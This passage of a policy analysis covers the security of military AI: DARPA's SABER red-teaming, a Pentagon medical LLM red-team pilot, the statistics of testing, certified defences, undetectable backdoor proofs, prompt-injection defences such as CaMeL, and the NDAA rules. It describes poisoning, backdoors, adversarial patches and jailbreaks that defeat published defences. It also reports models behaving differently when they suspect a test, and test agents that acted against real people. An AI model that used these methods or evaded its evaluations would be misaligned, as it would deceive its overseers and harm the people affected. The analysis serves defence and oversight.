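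DARPA wants ARTE to rise 10% above the baseline by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth. The red team could reach the last target without doing any more damage. If the baseline attack leaves the vehicle with 90% of its normal speed and has a time and cost of 0.6 each, its score with weights of 1 is 1/2.1, or 0.48. Halving the time and cost raises the score by 40%, to 1/1.5, or 0.67, but the vehicle still drives at 90% of its normal speed. This would be progress for the red team, but someone deciding whether to buy the vehicle would need to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

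### Two hundred medical testers

The Pentagon's best-known public exercise with language models concerned medicine, not targeting. It took place in autumn 2024, according to Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran it with the Defense Health Agency and other partners for the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

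Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models. The organisers used a crowd to get a large amount of data and a wide range of views. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the programme was meant to try out new ways of checking AI and to bring in people from different disciplines.

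The Pentagon reported more than 800 vulnerabilities when it published the results in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. That is about four per participant, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions participants asked or how serious each problem was. For example, 800 problems would be a rate of 1% if participants had 80,000 exchanges with the models, but 20% if they had 4,000. The total also does not show which of the three models was safest.

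Clinicians are well placed to notice a dangerous dose or a biased assumption about a patient, but they are less likely to try what an enemy intelligence service would, such as hiding an instruction in a medical record that the model will later read. The exercise therefore provides better evidence about accidental errors than about deliberate attacks.

CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that the Pentagon expects to turn the findings into standard test questions for future suppliers and tools. This would save later buyers from starting again. But if suppliers obtain the questions, they can train their models to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying weakness. The department would therefore need to keep some questions secret and replace the rest regularly.

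### When a realistic test does real harm

A realistic test can go wrong. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access while testing their hacking ability, because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people outside the test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

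The institute was testing AI as an attacker, whereas a military red team would treat an AI system as the target. But both face the same choice between realism and safety. A red team that planted false reports in Maven during a war could cause a real strike. Attacking a copy would be safer, but the copy may lack the live data feeds, tired staff and forgotten user accounts that an enemy would exploit.

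### A proposal for government-led exercises

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to do for advanced AI models what Eligible Receiver did for military networks. In the regular exercises they propose, teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' data stores and training computers. Private security companies, starting with various levels of access, would then try to corrupt a model. These companies would have full access and plenty of time in early rounds and lose those advantages in later ones, to show how strong the defences must be to stop them.

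One or two AI companies would volunteer in the first year, and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the government could require exercises at companies with large federal contracts. The detailed results would be classified, but all participating companies would receive anonymised lessons.

Banerjee and Aarne split the exercise in two because few people are expert in both hacking and machine learning. This would make it easier to find testers, but the two results may not combine into a reliable estimate for the whole attack. Suppose the intelligence team breaks in three times out of ten, and the private company, starting with full access, succeeds five times out of ten. Multiplying the two rates gives a 15% chance that the whole attack works, but that figure is right only if the intruders gained the kind of access that the company started with. If they could read the training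 data but not change it, the true chance might be close to zero. SABER is meant to avoid this problem by having the red team gain access and use it in the same operation.

The comparison with Eligible Receiver also has limits. The exercise showed that a government can react strongly when its own staff break in, but administrators knew how to fix many weaknesses in computer networks. An AI company that learns its model is easy to poison may have no reliable fix.

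### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose testers show a detector 300 randomly chosen scenes and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the detector fails on no more than about 1% of such scenes. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is practical with stored images but not with a real vehicle.

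This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the force will use the detector. Three hundred runs on one desert range in one dry week share the same light, soil and weather. They provide little evidence of how the detector would perform in snow, and statistically they may count as only a handful of independent trials.

Even a test on a perfectly random sample of scenes can't show how often the detector will fail against an enemy. Suppose the detector always fails when a launcher has a white diagonal stripe, and one scene in 100,000 contains such a launcher. The chance that 300 random scenes include a striped launcher is 0.3%, so the detector will almost certainly pass. The enemy then paints a stripe on every launcher, and the detector misses them all. Its failure rate on random scenes really is far below 1%, but that rate doesn't apply to scenes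 the enemy has altered.

### What it means when a red team finds nothing

A red team does choose its inputs, so its failure to find a weakness is better evidence than a set of random trials. How much better depends on the team. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that a detector has a serious flaw, and hires a team that would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is

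(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 62%.

If the team would find the flaw only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the official's estimate from 80% to 78%. In practice, nobody knows these detection rates. One way to estimate them is to plant known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the team finds, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Passed tests call for caution because researchers broke most published defences against adversarial examples after the designers had tested them.

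The enemy may also have far more resources than the red team. Drawing on RAND's work on protecting model weights, Banerjee and Aarne describe three levels of attacker:

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major criminal group | About 10 | Not given | Up to $1 million |
| Standard operation by a capable intelligence service | About 100 | About a year | Up to $10 million |
| Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 | Several years | Close to $1 billion |

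SABER's two publicly reported contracts total about $8 million over two years. The government team's budget is not public, and there may be other contracts. A system that withstood the whole programme would probably be hard for a standard intelligence operation to compromise, but the result would be little evidence that it could withstand a leading state's top-priority effort.

### When the model changes after the test

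A test result applies only to the version tested. When engineers retrain a detector to recognise a new disguise, they change its weights and may introduce a weakness the old version lacked. Replacing one language model with another changes far more, as when Maven's users moved from Claude to Grok and ChatGPT. Each SABER exercise lasts nine months, while the Pentagon wants to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

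Engineers can store every successful attack and rerun it automatically after each update. This takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned. But an adversarial patch designed for the old weights may fail against the new ones even if the new model is no more robust, so the red team has to design a new patch to find out. A force that can't repeat the whole exercise could at least redesign the few attacks that worked best last time.

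### What SABER leaves out

DARPA limits SABER to discriminative AI, its term for models that interpret data rather than generate text or images, and has told potential contractors that language models are excluded. The limit is sensible for a programme on vehicles and drones that troops may use within a few years. But the exercises will not test whether a hidden instruction in a captured document can change Maven's summary of it, or whether an analyst would notice.

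Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry is already red-teaming language models but neglecting the older kinds of AI that weapons use. But AI companies mostly test their own general products, and they may never see how a military version behaves when connected to secret reports, permission rules and other software. The red team for such a system therefore has to work inside the classified network.

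Poisoning is harder to test, especially in large language models. SABER can try it because its perception models are fairly small and the exercises include retraining. For a language model, a poisoned document has to pass the filters, influence the original training, and still have an effect after all the later training. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to red-team this. If testers poisoned a real training run and could not remove the result, the company might have to start again at enormous cost. Banerjee and Aarne suggest attacking a separate replica of the training system, but are not sure this would be realistic enough. A replica that trained a smaller model to save money could also mislead the testers, since the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked far more often in their largest model than in their smallest.

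A red team that examines a finished model doesn't know which backdoor trigger to look for. Banerjee and Aarne think a team that can only send inputs and read outputs is unlikely to find even basic backdoors. Testers who can inspect the weights have a better chance, but an attacker can design a backdoor to escape that inspection too.

### Models that suspect a test

Language models can also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. This can happen without hostile aims, because training may have rewarded careful behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

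A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving better as a result, and the figure does not show how often this model did behave better. In the worst case, a model would always behave well when it suspected a test. If it suspected one in 96% of 300 trials, only the other 12 would show how it behaves when it does not. If it passed all 12, testers could be 95% confident only that its failure rate in that condition is below about 22%. Had it suspected a test in none of the 300 trials and passed them all, that bound would be about 1%.

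A model may easily detect a military test from clues such as invented brigades, tidy documents and a convenient opportunity to misbehave. Testers can make their cases more realistic by using old intelligence reports and mixing test questions into an analyst's normal work. They can also compare the model's behaviour with and without obvious signs of a test, and treat any large difference as a finding.

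This is not a concern for a simple launcher detector, which has no general knowledge about tests. But a backdoor in its weights would have a similar effect, because it stays hidden in any test that lacks the trigger.

### Findings that nobody fixes

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming is only for show unless someone tracks the findings, prioritises them, makes the repairs and checks that the repairs have not caused new problems. SABER will do only part of this. DARPA will pass feedback to the blue teams, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme, so someone else has to pay for the repairs. The Pentagon has been slow to make even simple ones. Three of the recommendations on ordinary security that its inspector general made in 2020 are still open.

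Some weaknesses that red teams find cannot be fully fixed. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples in image classifiers for over a decade with little progress in preventing them. They compare such weaknesses to Spectre, a family of processor flaws that engineers cannot remove in general. The processor industry blocks particular attacks where it can and adds other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording an unfixable weakness as a whole class, so that nobody assumes that blocking one adversarial patch protects against all of them.

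A commander can also work around a weakness that engineers can't fix. If a red team shows that a roof pattern hides trucks from low-flying drones, the commander can send a radar aircraft with the drones or stop relying on the detector along one road. These measures take time and equipment, and the commander will know to use them only if the testing office shares its classified report.

### The strongest reply

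Supporters of red-teaming can accept all these limits and still make a good case for it. They can argue that a red team is useful if it shows which weaknesses matter most and makes the enemy's task harder, even if it can't prove that a system is secure.

Suppose a red team finds three ways to defeat a reconnaissance drone that normally completes 90% of its missions:

| Attack | Time needed | Cost | Missions completed under attack |
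|---|---|---|---|
| Alter images in a badly protected training database | 2 days | $20,000 | 30% |
| Project misleading patterns onto the target | 3 weeks | $300,000 | 60% |
| Print a patch for the target | 5 weeks | $100,000 | 85% |

The results suggest that the drone's owners should protect the database first. Once it is protected, the cheapest remaining attack that does serious damage costs 15 times as much and takes ten times as long. A militia might give up then, although a large state would not. Without the exercise, the owners might have spent their money on defending against patches instead, because so many published studies are about them.

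Commercial language models provide some evidence that attacks can be made to take more effort in this way. The time British government testers needed to find a general method of getting round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Red-teaming probably contributed to this increase, because the testers work with developers to strengthen the models' protections. But the testers could still get round the protections of every system they tested.

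The reply also suggests that a red team should describe the easiest serious attack it found, the access and time the attack required, the version of the model, and the methods it did not try, rather than simply declare that a drone passed. A buyer can then compare the resources the attack required with those of a likely enemy. The reported resources are an upper limit on what the enemy would need, because a different team might later find an easier attack.

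## How far can security be designed into a system that learns?

A red team looks for weaknesses in an existing tool. Security by design means planning protections before writing the code, so that some weaknesses never arise and others do little harm. Much of a tool like Maven is ordinary software, such as databases, map displays and user accounts, which engineers have decades of experience protecting. They have far less control over the detectors and language models at its centre.

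### How it works for ordinary software

The designers of a program that stores a "no strike" list of schools and hospitals, for example, begin with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. One rule might be that two named officers must approve the removal of any entry. A tester can check this by trying to remove an entry with only one approval, and a reviewer can read the few lines of code that enforce the rule.

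The designers then limit each part of the software to what it needs to do, a practice called least privilege. The map display needs to read the list but not change it, so they give it read-only access. They also run the display and the list as separate components with one narrow connection between them, so a hacker who takes over the display still can't delete a school from the list.

Updates need protection too, because a fake update could remove the other protections. So the developer marks each new version with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The computer won't install a version whose signature doesn't match. These measures work even though programmers make mistakes. If the display has a bug, the permissions on the list still apply.

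### What the Pentagon's guide carries over

The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) helps programmes choose from the US government's catalogue of standard security measures. It separates the model from the "infrastructure layer", the computers, storage and networks that run the model. The main change in the July 2025 version was a list of measures for the model itself. Most of the traditional measures still apply, as the table shows for a launcher detector.

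| Measure | How it applies to the detector | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, least privilege | Only a few engineers can change the training images or the weights | An enemy disguises a launcher, which needs no access |
| Data provenance | A record shows where each image came from and who altered it | A genuine image shows a scene the enemy arranged |
| Integrity checks | A drone refuses weights that someone has altered | The approved weights already contain a weakness |
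| Isolation | Training runs on a network cut off from others | The tool has to take in some enemy material to be useful |
| Monitoring | Staff get an alert if detections suddenly drop | A disguise hides only a few launchers |

The guide calls for cryptographic integrity checks and code authentication. Signing the file that holds the weights is a natural way to provide both. For training data, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend signing the original dataset, having each person who changes it sign the new version, and keeping a record of changes that cannot be rewritten. If the dataset fails its check when a training run begins, engineers should stop the run and look for tampering. The check would catch a hacker who relabelled launchers as trucks, but not a hostile worker who applied the wrong labels before anyone signed them. The record would still help engineers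 find that worker's other labels.

Some of the DoD guide's advice on monitoring is specific to AI. It warns that an enemy may flood a system with junk data to influence its output, or send inputs that make monitoring consume more resources. It also advises keeping earlier configurations, so that engineers can return to the old model if a new one behaves strangely.

The guide gives much less help against evasion. It lists evasion among 23 threats to systems in use and recommends the same general measures for all of them: configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. The scanners look for known software flaws, and no catalogue of those flaws covers a learned weakness such as a detector's failure to spot launchers with white stripes. If engineers can't fix a serious flaw before deployment, an official may approve the system anyway, with a written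 plan to deal with the flaw. That makes sense when a software update is late, but engineers may never be able to fix a learned weakness.

Responsibility is also unclear. The guide states that the officials who approve a system's security "are not responsible for model performance", although they should consider it. A printed patch that hides a vehicle is a security problem that appears as poor performance. Unless a programme assigns such problems to someone, security staff and accuracy testers may each assume the other is handling them.

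### What does not carry over

Nobody can write a complete specification of a tank. "A tracked vehicle with a turret and a large gun" also describes many self-propelled howitzers, and it leaves open whether to count a burnt-out hull, an inflatable copy, or a shape under a tarpaulin with a barrel sticking out. Engineers therefore train a detector on thousands of labelled pictures instead of giving it a definition, but the labels give the right answer only for those pictures. Testers can check the detector against the labels, but not against a full statement of what the commander wants, because none exists.

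Engineers can't apply least privilege inside the model either. In the no-strike program, they can find the code that deletes an entry and restrict it, but a detector may use the same weights to recognise gun barrels, shadows and paint, so it has no separate part to restrict. They can still control what goes into the model and what other software does with its output.

A system that learns is also harder to repair, because retraining it to fix some errors can introduce others. Suppose a detector labels 9,200 of 10,000 test images correctly, and after engineers retrain it on snow scenes it gets 9,300 right. The new version may have corrected 350 images and spoiled 250 that the old one got right. If most of those 250 show launchers under bridges, retraining has replaced one hiding place with another, even though the score went up. Engineers can look for this by comparing the versions image by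 image, but only for situations that someone thought to include in the test.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Developers can make a detector harder to fool through adversarial training, which repeatedly generates attacks on the current version of the model and teaches it the right answers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well this works. One of its tests uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones, including on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 categories. In the ImageNet test, the attacker may change each value by up to 4 steps.

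| Test | Model | Correct on normal images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A typical ordinary model | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | The most robust model | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet | The most accurate ordinary model | 91.0% | Not reported |
| ImageNet | The most robust model | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 scores 99.5%, and the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on normal images, a much larger gap than the first two rows show. Part of this gap comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, the robust versions were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

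Models have become better at resisting attacks since 2018, when a well-known model classified 44% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. But the newest models on the RobustBench leaderboard date from 2024, and the scores under attack are upper limits, because a better attack can lower them. One model's RobustBench score fell from 75.3% to 73.1% when testers tried a further attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a larger drop for an ImageNet model, from 48.4% under one standard attack to 42.4% under a stronger combination of attacks.

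Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose an ordinary detector gets 91% of normal images right and none of the attacked ones, while a robust detector gets 78.8% and 62.1%. If *q* is the share of images that the enemy has altered, the two are equally accurate overall when

0.91(1 − *q*) = 0.788(1 − *q*) + 0.621*q*,

which gives *q* ≈ 16%. Below that, the robust detector makes more mistakes in total. A commander might still prefer it, because the altered images are likely to be the ones with launchers in them. The force could also run both detectors and have an analyst look at any image on which they disagree.

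The calculation makes the robust detector look better than it is, because adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A model that has learned to ignore faint changes across a whole image may still fail when a bright patch covers a small part of it.

### How randomised smoothing gives a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer, whereas a leaderboard score shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and reports the most common answer.

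Let *σ* be the strength of the noise, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Let *p*A be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The reported answer stays the same for every change smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

To find the size of a change, square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, then

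*R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two categories, launcher and truck. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the original image, with 99% of the cloud on the launcher side of the classifier's boundary. The attacker wants to push the centre until more than half of the cloud is on the truck side. The boundary that would help the attacker most is flat and perpendicular to the push. But a flat boundary that cuts off only 1% of the cloud must be 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. Any shorter push leaves most of the cloud on the launcher side.

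The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it holds for a very large network, or even for one that a hostile supplier trained. Its weakness is the size of *R*. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Spread evenly over all of them, a change of 1.16 comes to

1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003

per value, less than one step on the usual scale of 255.

A physical patch changes the image far too much for the guarantee to cover. The two-metre roof decal described earlier covers about 36 × 36 pixels, or 3,888 colour values. If it changes each value by 0.5, the total change is √3,888 × 0.5 ≈ 31, about 27 times *R*. To stay within the guarantee, the decal could change each value by only about 0.019, or five steps out of 255, which would give an enemy little reason to print it. Stronger noise would not solve the problem. With the same probabilities, covering the decal would take a *σ*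 of about 13, which is 13 times the whole range from black to white, and that much noise would hide the picture.

Some other certified defences against patches cover different parts of the image in turn and check whether the model's answers agree. Their proofs hold only for patches up to an assumed size, and the enemy decides how large a patch to print. An enemy can also turn the launcher sideways or drive it under a tree, which changes the image far more than any of these proofs allows.

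Smoothing also makes the classifier less accurate, because it has to work on noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet:

| Size of change covered | Correct and guaranteed | Correct on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later researchers have raised these accuracies. But Cohen and colleagues also proved that *R* is the largest guarantee the two probabilities alone can support, so raising *R* requires knowing more about the classifier.

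The method also needs a lot of computing power, because the software can only estimate *p*A by running the classifier many times. If 300 noisy copies are all classified as "launcher", *p*A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for 300 faultless trials. Doing this for every frame from a drone that films 30 frames a second takes 9,000 runs a second. Even then, the method guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so if the detector mistakes a launcher for a truck, smoothing may make that mistake very stable.

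### Backdoors that no test can find

A military that buys a model also has to worry about who trained it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in two situations, a buyer cannot always find a backdoor planted by a hostile supplier.

In the first case, the buyer can run the model but can't study its weights. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If that assumption holds, then for any training method, a supplier can deliver a backdoored model that no efficient test can tell from an honest one. The supplier can change almost any answer by slightly altering the input. For anyone else, finding even one input on which the two models differ would be as hard as forging a digital signature.

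In the second situation, the buyer has the weights and the training data. The result here covers only certain simple networks. For these, the supplier can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers the program uses, and no efficient test will reveal the tampering. A test is efficient, roughly, if its running time doesn't become impractically long as the model grows. For one type of network, the proof assumes that some well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

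The networks in the second result have a single hidden layer, whereas modern detectors have dozens of layers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice version, an outsider without the key can find adversarial examples more powerful than those the backdoor provides, so the backdoor would give the supplier little advantage. Their own construction covers many deep networks and gives the supplier a large advantage, but the first layer has to be random and fixed. It also has a different effect, letting the supplier make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

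In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for standard image classifiers, which are closer to the models people use. The proof assumes that a certain statistical problem is hard. Three existing backdoor detectors did little better than guessing. However, the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which a buyer might notice if the original's accuracy was public. A hash check against the original developer's file would also reveal the change.

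All these proofs concern a supplier who controls the training or the finished weights. They don't show that an outsider who plants documents on the web can create an undetectable backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave traces. For a military buyer, the results mean that inspecting a delivered model can't replace knowing who trained it and how.

A force can avoid the problem by training the model itself, if it can trust its own staff and does not build on anything others have trained. It can also ask the supplier for a mathematical proof that the training ran as agreed. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the buyer could supply or several parties could generate together. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself. It also requires both sides to agree on the training method in advance,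 which is difficult if the buyer is paying for the supplier's expertise.

A buyer can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise, as in smoothing, can mask a small trigger, but a supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can choose a larger trigger. Further training on clean data is unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but never changes under the usual training method. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor only some of the time.

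*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a buyer can provably remove a backdoor for some tasks. Suppose the correct answer follows a rule such as *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*), which holds for simple linear functions. To get the answer for a suspicious input *x*, the buyer picks a random *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and *r* instead, and subtracts the second output from the first. The model never receives *x*, so a trigger hidden in *x* has no effect. The method depends on having such a rule, and nobody knows one for recognising launchers.

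### Twelve defences for language models

Language models also have defences that work only until someone attacks them seriously. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which are attempts by the user to get round a model's safety rules. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

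| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Remind the model which text to obey | Over 95% of attacks worked |
| Training on known attacks | Teach the model to resist similar ones | 96–100% |
| Filters | A second model blocks suspicious text | 71% for one filter, over 90% for three |
| Hidden checks | Run a secret test that an injection would disturb | The attacks beat both defences tested |

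The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. One defence that trained a model to resist injection let through 2% of attacks from a fixed list but 96% of the new ones. People were better attackers than software. In a competition with more than 500 participants, the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario where the two were compared, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

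The automated search beat one of the hidden checks 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked, and 76% of the time without that knowledge. Keeping the design secret would have helped, but it would not have stopped most attacks.

These rates are higher than an enemy could expect against a classified tool. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who had plenty of computing power and could try repeatedly, and in some tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score. An enemy who plants a report for Maven to process may never learn how it affected the model's output. Filters also stop careless attackers, so a force has good reason to use them as one layer among several.

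The tests of Claude Opus 5 described earlier suggest that newer models resist injection much better. But Nasr and colleagues point out that when a defence passes an evaluation, this shows only that the testers did not break it.

### Why instructions and data mix

Databases can resist SQL injection because they receive commands and data separately. A language model has no such boundary, since the same weights process the analyst's question and the enemy's news article. Developers can put special markers around the article and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but the markers are only tokens that it has learned from examples to treat as a boundary, and nothing in the software enforces that boundary.

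Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in its December 2025 guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. It advised them to reduce the harm a successful attack can do.

### How CaMeL limits the damage

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that puts the security boundary outside the model. CaMeL uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted documents and extracts information, but it can't send messages, open files or change the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks each action against a set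 of rules before allowing it.

Suppose an analyst asks the tool to summarise today's reports on the 14th Missile Brigade and send the summary to a colonel. The first model writes a program with those steps before anyone opens a report. If one report contains a hidden instruction to send the agency's files to another address, the instruction may fool the second model, but that model cannot send anything. If it returns the enemy's address instead of the colonel's, the software can detect that the address came from an untrusted report and reject it.

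CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks for AI agents, compared with 84% for a system without this protection. It does worst when the next step depends on the contents of a document. For example, if an analyst asks it to read a captured order and look up any units mentioned, the first model has to plan the lookups without seeing the order. Someone also has to write the rules. If they are too strict, the analyst will get repeated requests for permission and, when busy, may start to approve them all.

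CaMeL also does little to protect the content of a summary. The second model still reads the enemy's text, so a hidden instruction could make it leave out the satellite report that shows empty sheds. The program would run correctly and send the colonel a false summary. This may be the more serious attack for a tool whose main job is to inform people. A partial fix is to have the model read each report separately and show the analyst one line for each. The enemy's article could then corrupt the line about that article but couldn't remove the line about the satellite report. The analyst would have more to read, and the model would be less able to connect reports.

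### Planning for the model to fail

Since engineers can't rule out failure, the most useful design decisions concern what happens when the model is wrong. One option is to add a second sensor, which helps most if the two don't fail together. If a camera detector and a thermal detector each miss 20% of disguised launchers, and their failures are unrelated, only 4% get past both. But if both detectors were built on the same public backbone, and a shared weakness makes them miss the same 10% of launchers, about 11% get past both. If a programme needs independent detectors, its first contract should therefore require different backbones and training data, because changing them later means starting again.

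A second decision is how much authority to give the tool. A detector that proposes targets does not need the power to edit the no-strike list. Ordinary software can enforce that limit even if an enemy completely controls the detector's output. The same software could block a target until someone has checked its record against a recent image. This rule might have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab, if the person checking had recognised a school. It would also slow attacks on mobile launchers, which may leave before the new image arrives, so commanders might want a different rule for those.

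The force also needs a fallback. The DoD guide requires models to "fail in known state", which for a detector could mean reporting "unknown" and sending the image to an analyst. But the guide assigns contingency plans, along with their training and tests, to the infrastructure layer rather than the model. That works for a crashed server, which operators notice at once, but a deceived detector keeps producing output that looks normal, so somebody has to look for the failure.

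One check is to fly the drone over 20 of the force's own vehicles each day and count how many the detector misses. If it normally misses 5%, it will miss five or more by chance only about once a year, so that result would be a good reason to stop and investigate. The check would reveal a corrupted update or the effect of unusual weather. It would reveal the effect of the enemy's new paint pattern only if the force had copied the pattern onto its own vehicles.

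Once operators decide to stop using the model, they need another way to do the work. They may be able to load the previous version, but it may have the same weakness. Working by hand is harder than it used to be. If 20 people with Maven can do what once took more than 2,000, those 20 could handle only about 1% of that work without it. A realistic fallback plan would identify the most important 1%, and the staff would need to have practised the plan before the war.

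## Do present rules and the pace of deployment leave room for these safeguards?

Red-teaming a detector, retraining it on a different backbone and practising without it can each take months. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy allows only 30 days to put a new frontier model into service, but Congress and the White House have also ordered the department to secure and test its AI. Whether the safeguards get enough time depends on how strict those orders are and who carries them out.

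### What Congress required

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act, and the act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write and carry out a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must cover tampering with models, data leaks, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, attacks through suppliers, and serialisation attacks, in which harmful code hidden in a model's file runs when a computer loads the file.

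*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to draw up security practices against data poisoning, insider threats, theft and tampering, and then change its purchasing rules so that companies building or hosting its AI follow them. The practices must cover model weights and training data as well as code. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

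Neither section names evasion. An enemy who paints a launcher to disguise it doesn't tamper with any software, so an office could work through the listed threats without testing a detector against disguises. The lists are not exhaustive, and section 1513 calls for "all relevant aspects" of security, so the Pentagon is free to add evasion. But its own tailoring guide offers little help against evasion.

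Section 1513 also leaves the Pentagon considerable room on timing. Congress set a deadline for a progress update but none for the framework itself, and told the department to weigh the benefits of security against the disadvantages of slowing AI down. It wanted the framework to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' computer security, but the department is now rewriting that scheme. The Pentagon suspended its second phase on 13 July 2026, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that officials were still reviewing contractors' comments on how to reform the scheme in September.

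The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises other relevant sections. Section 1507 stops the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless he sends Congress a certification, but it doesn't require those teams to learn how to attack AI. Section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with some exceptions. The ban is fairly easy to enforce, but it doesn't address backdoors that an enemy plants in an American model.

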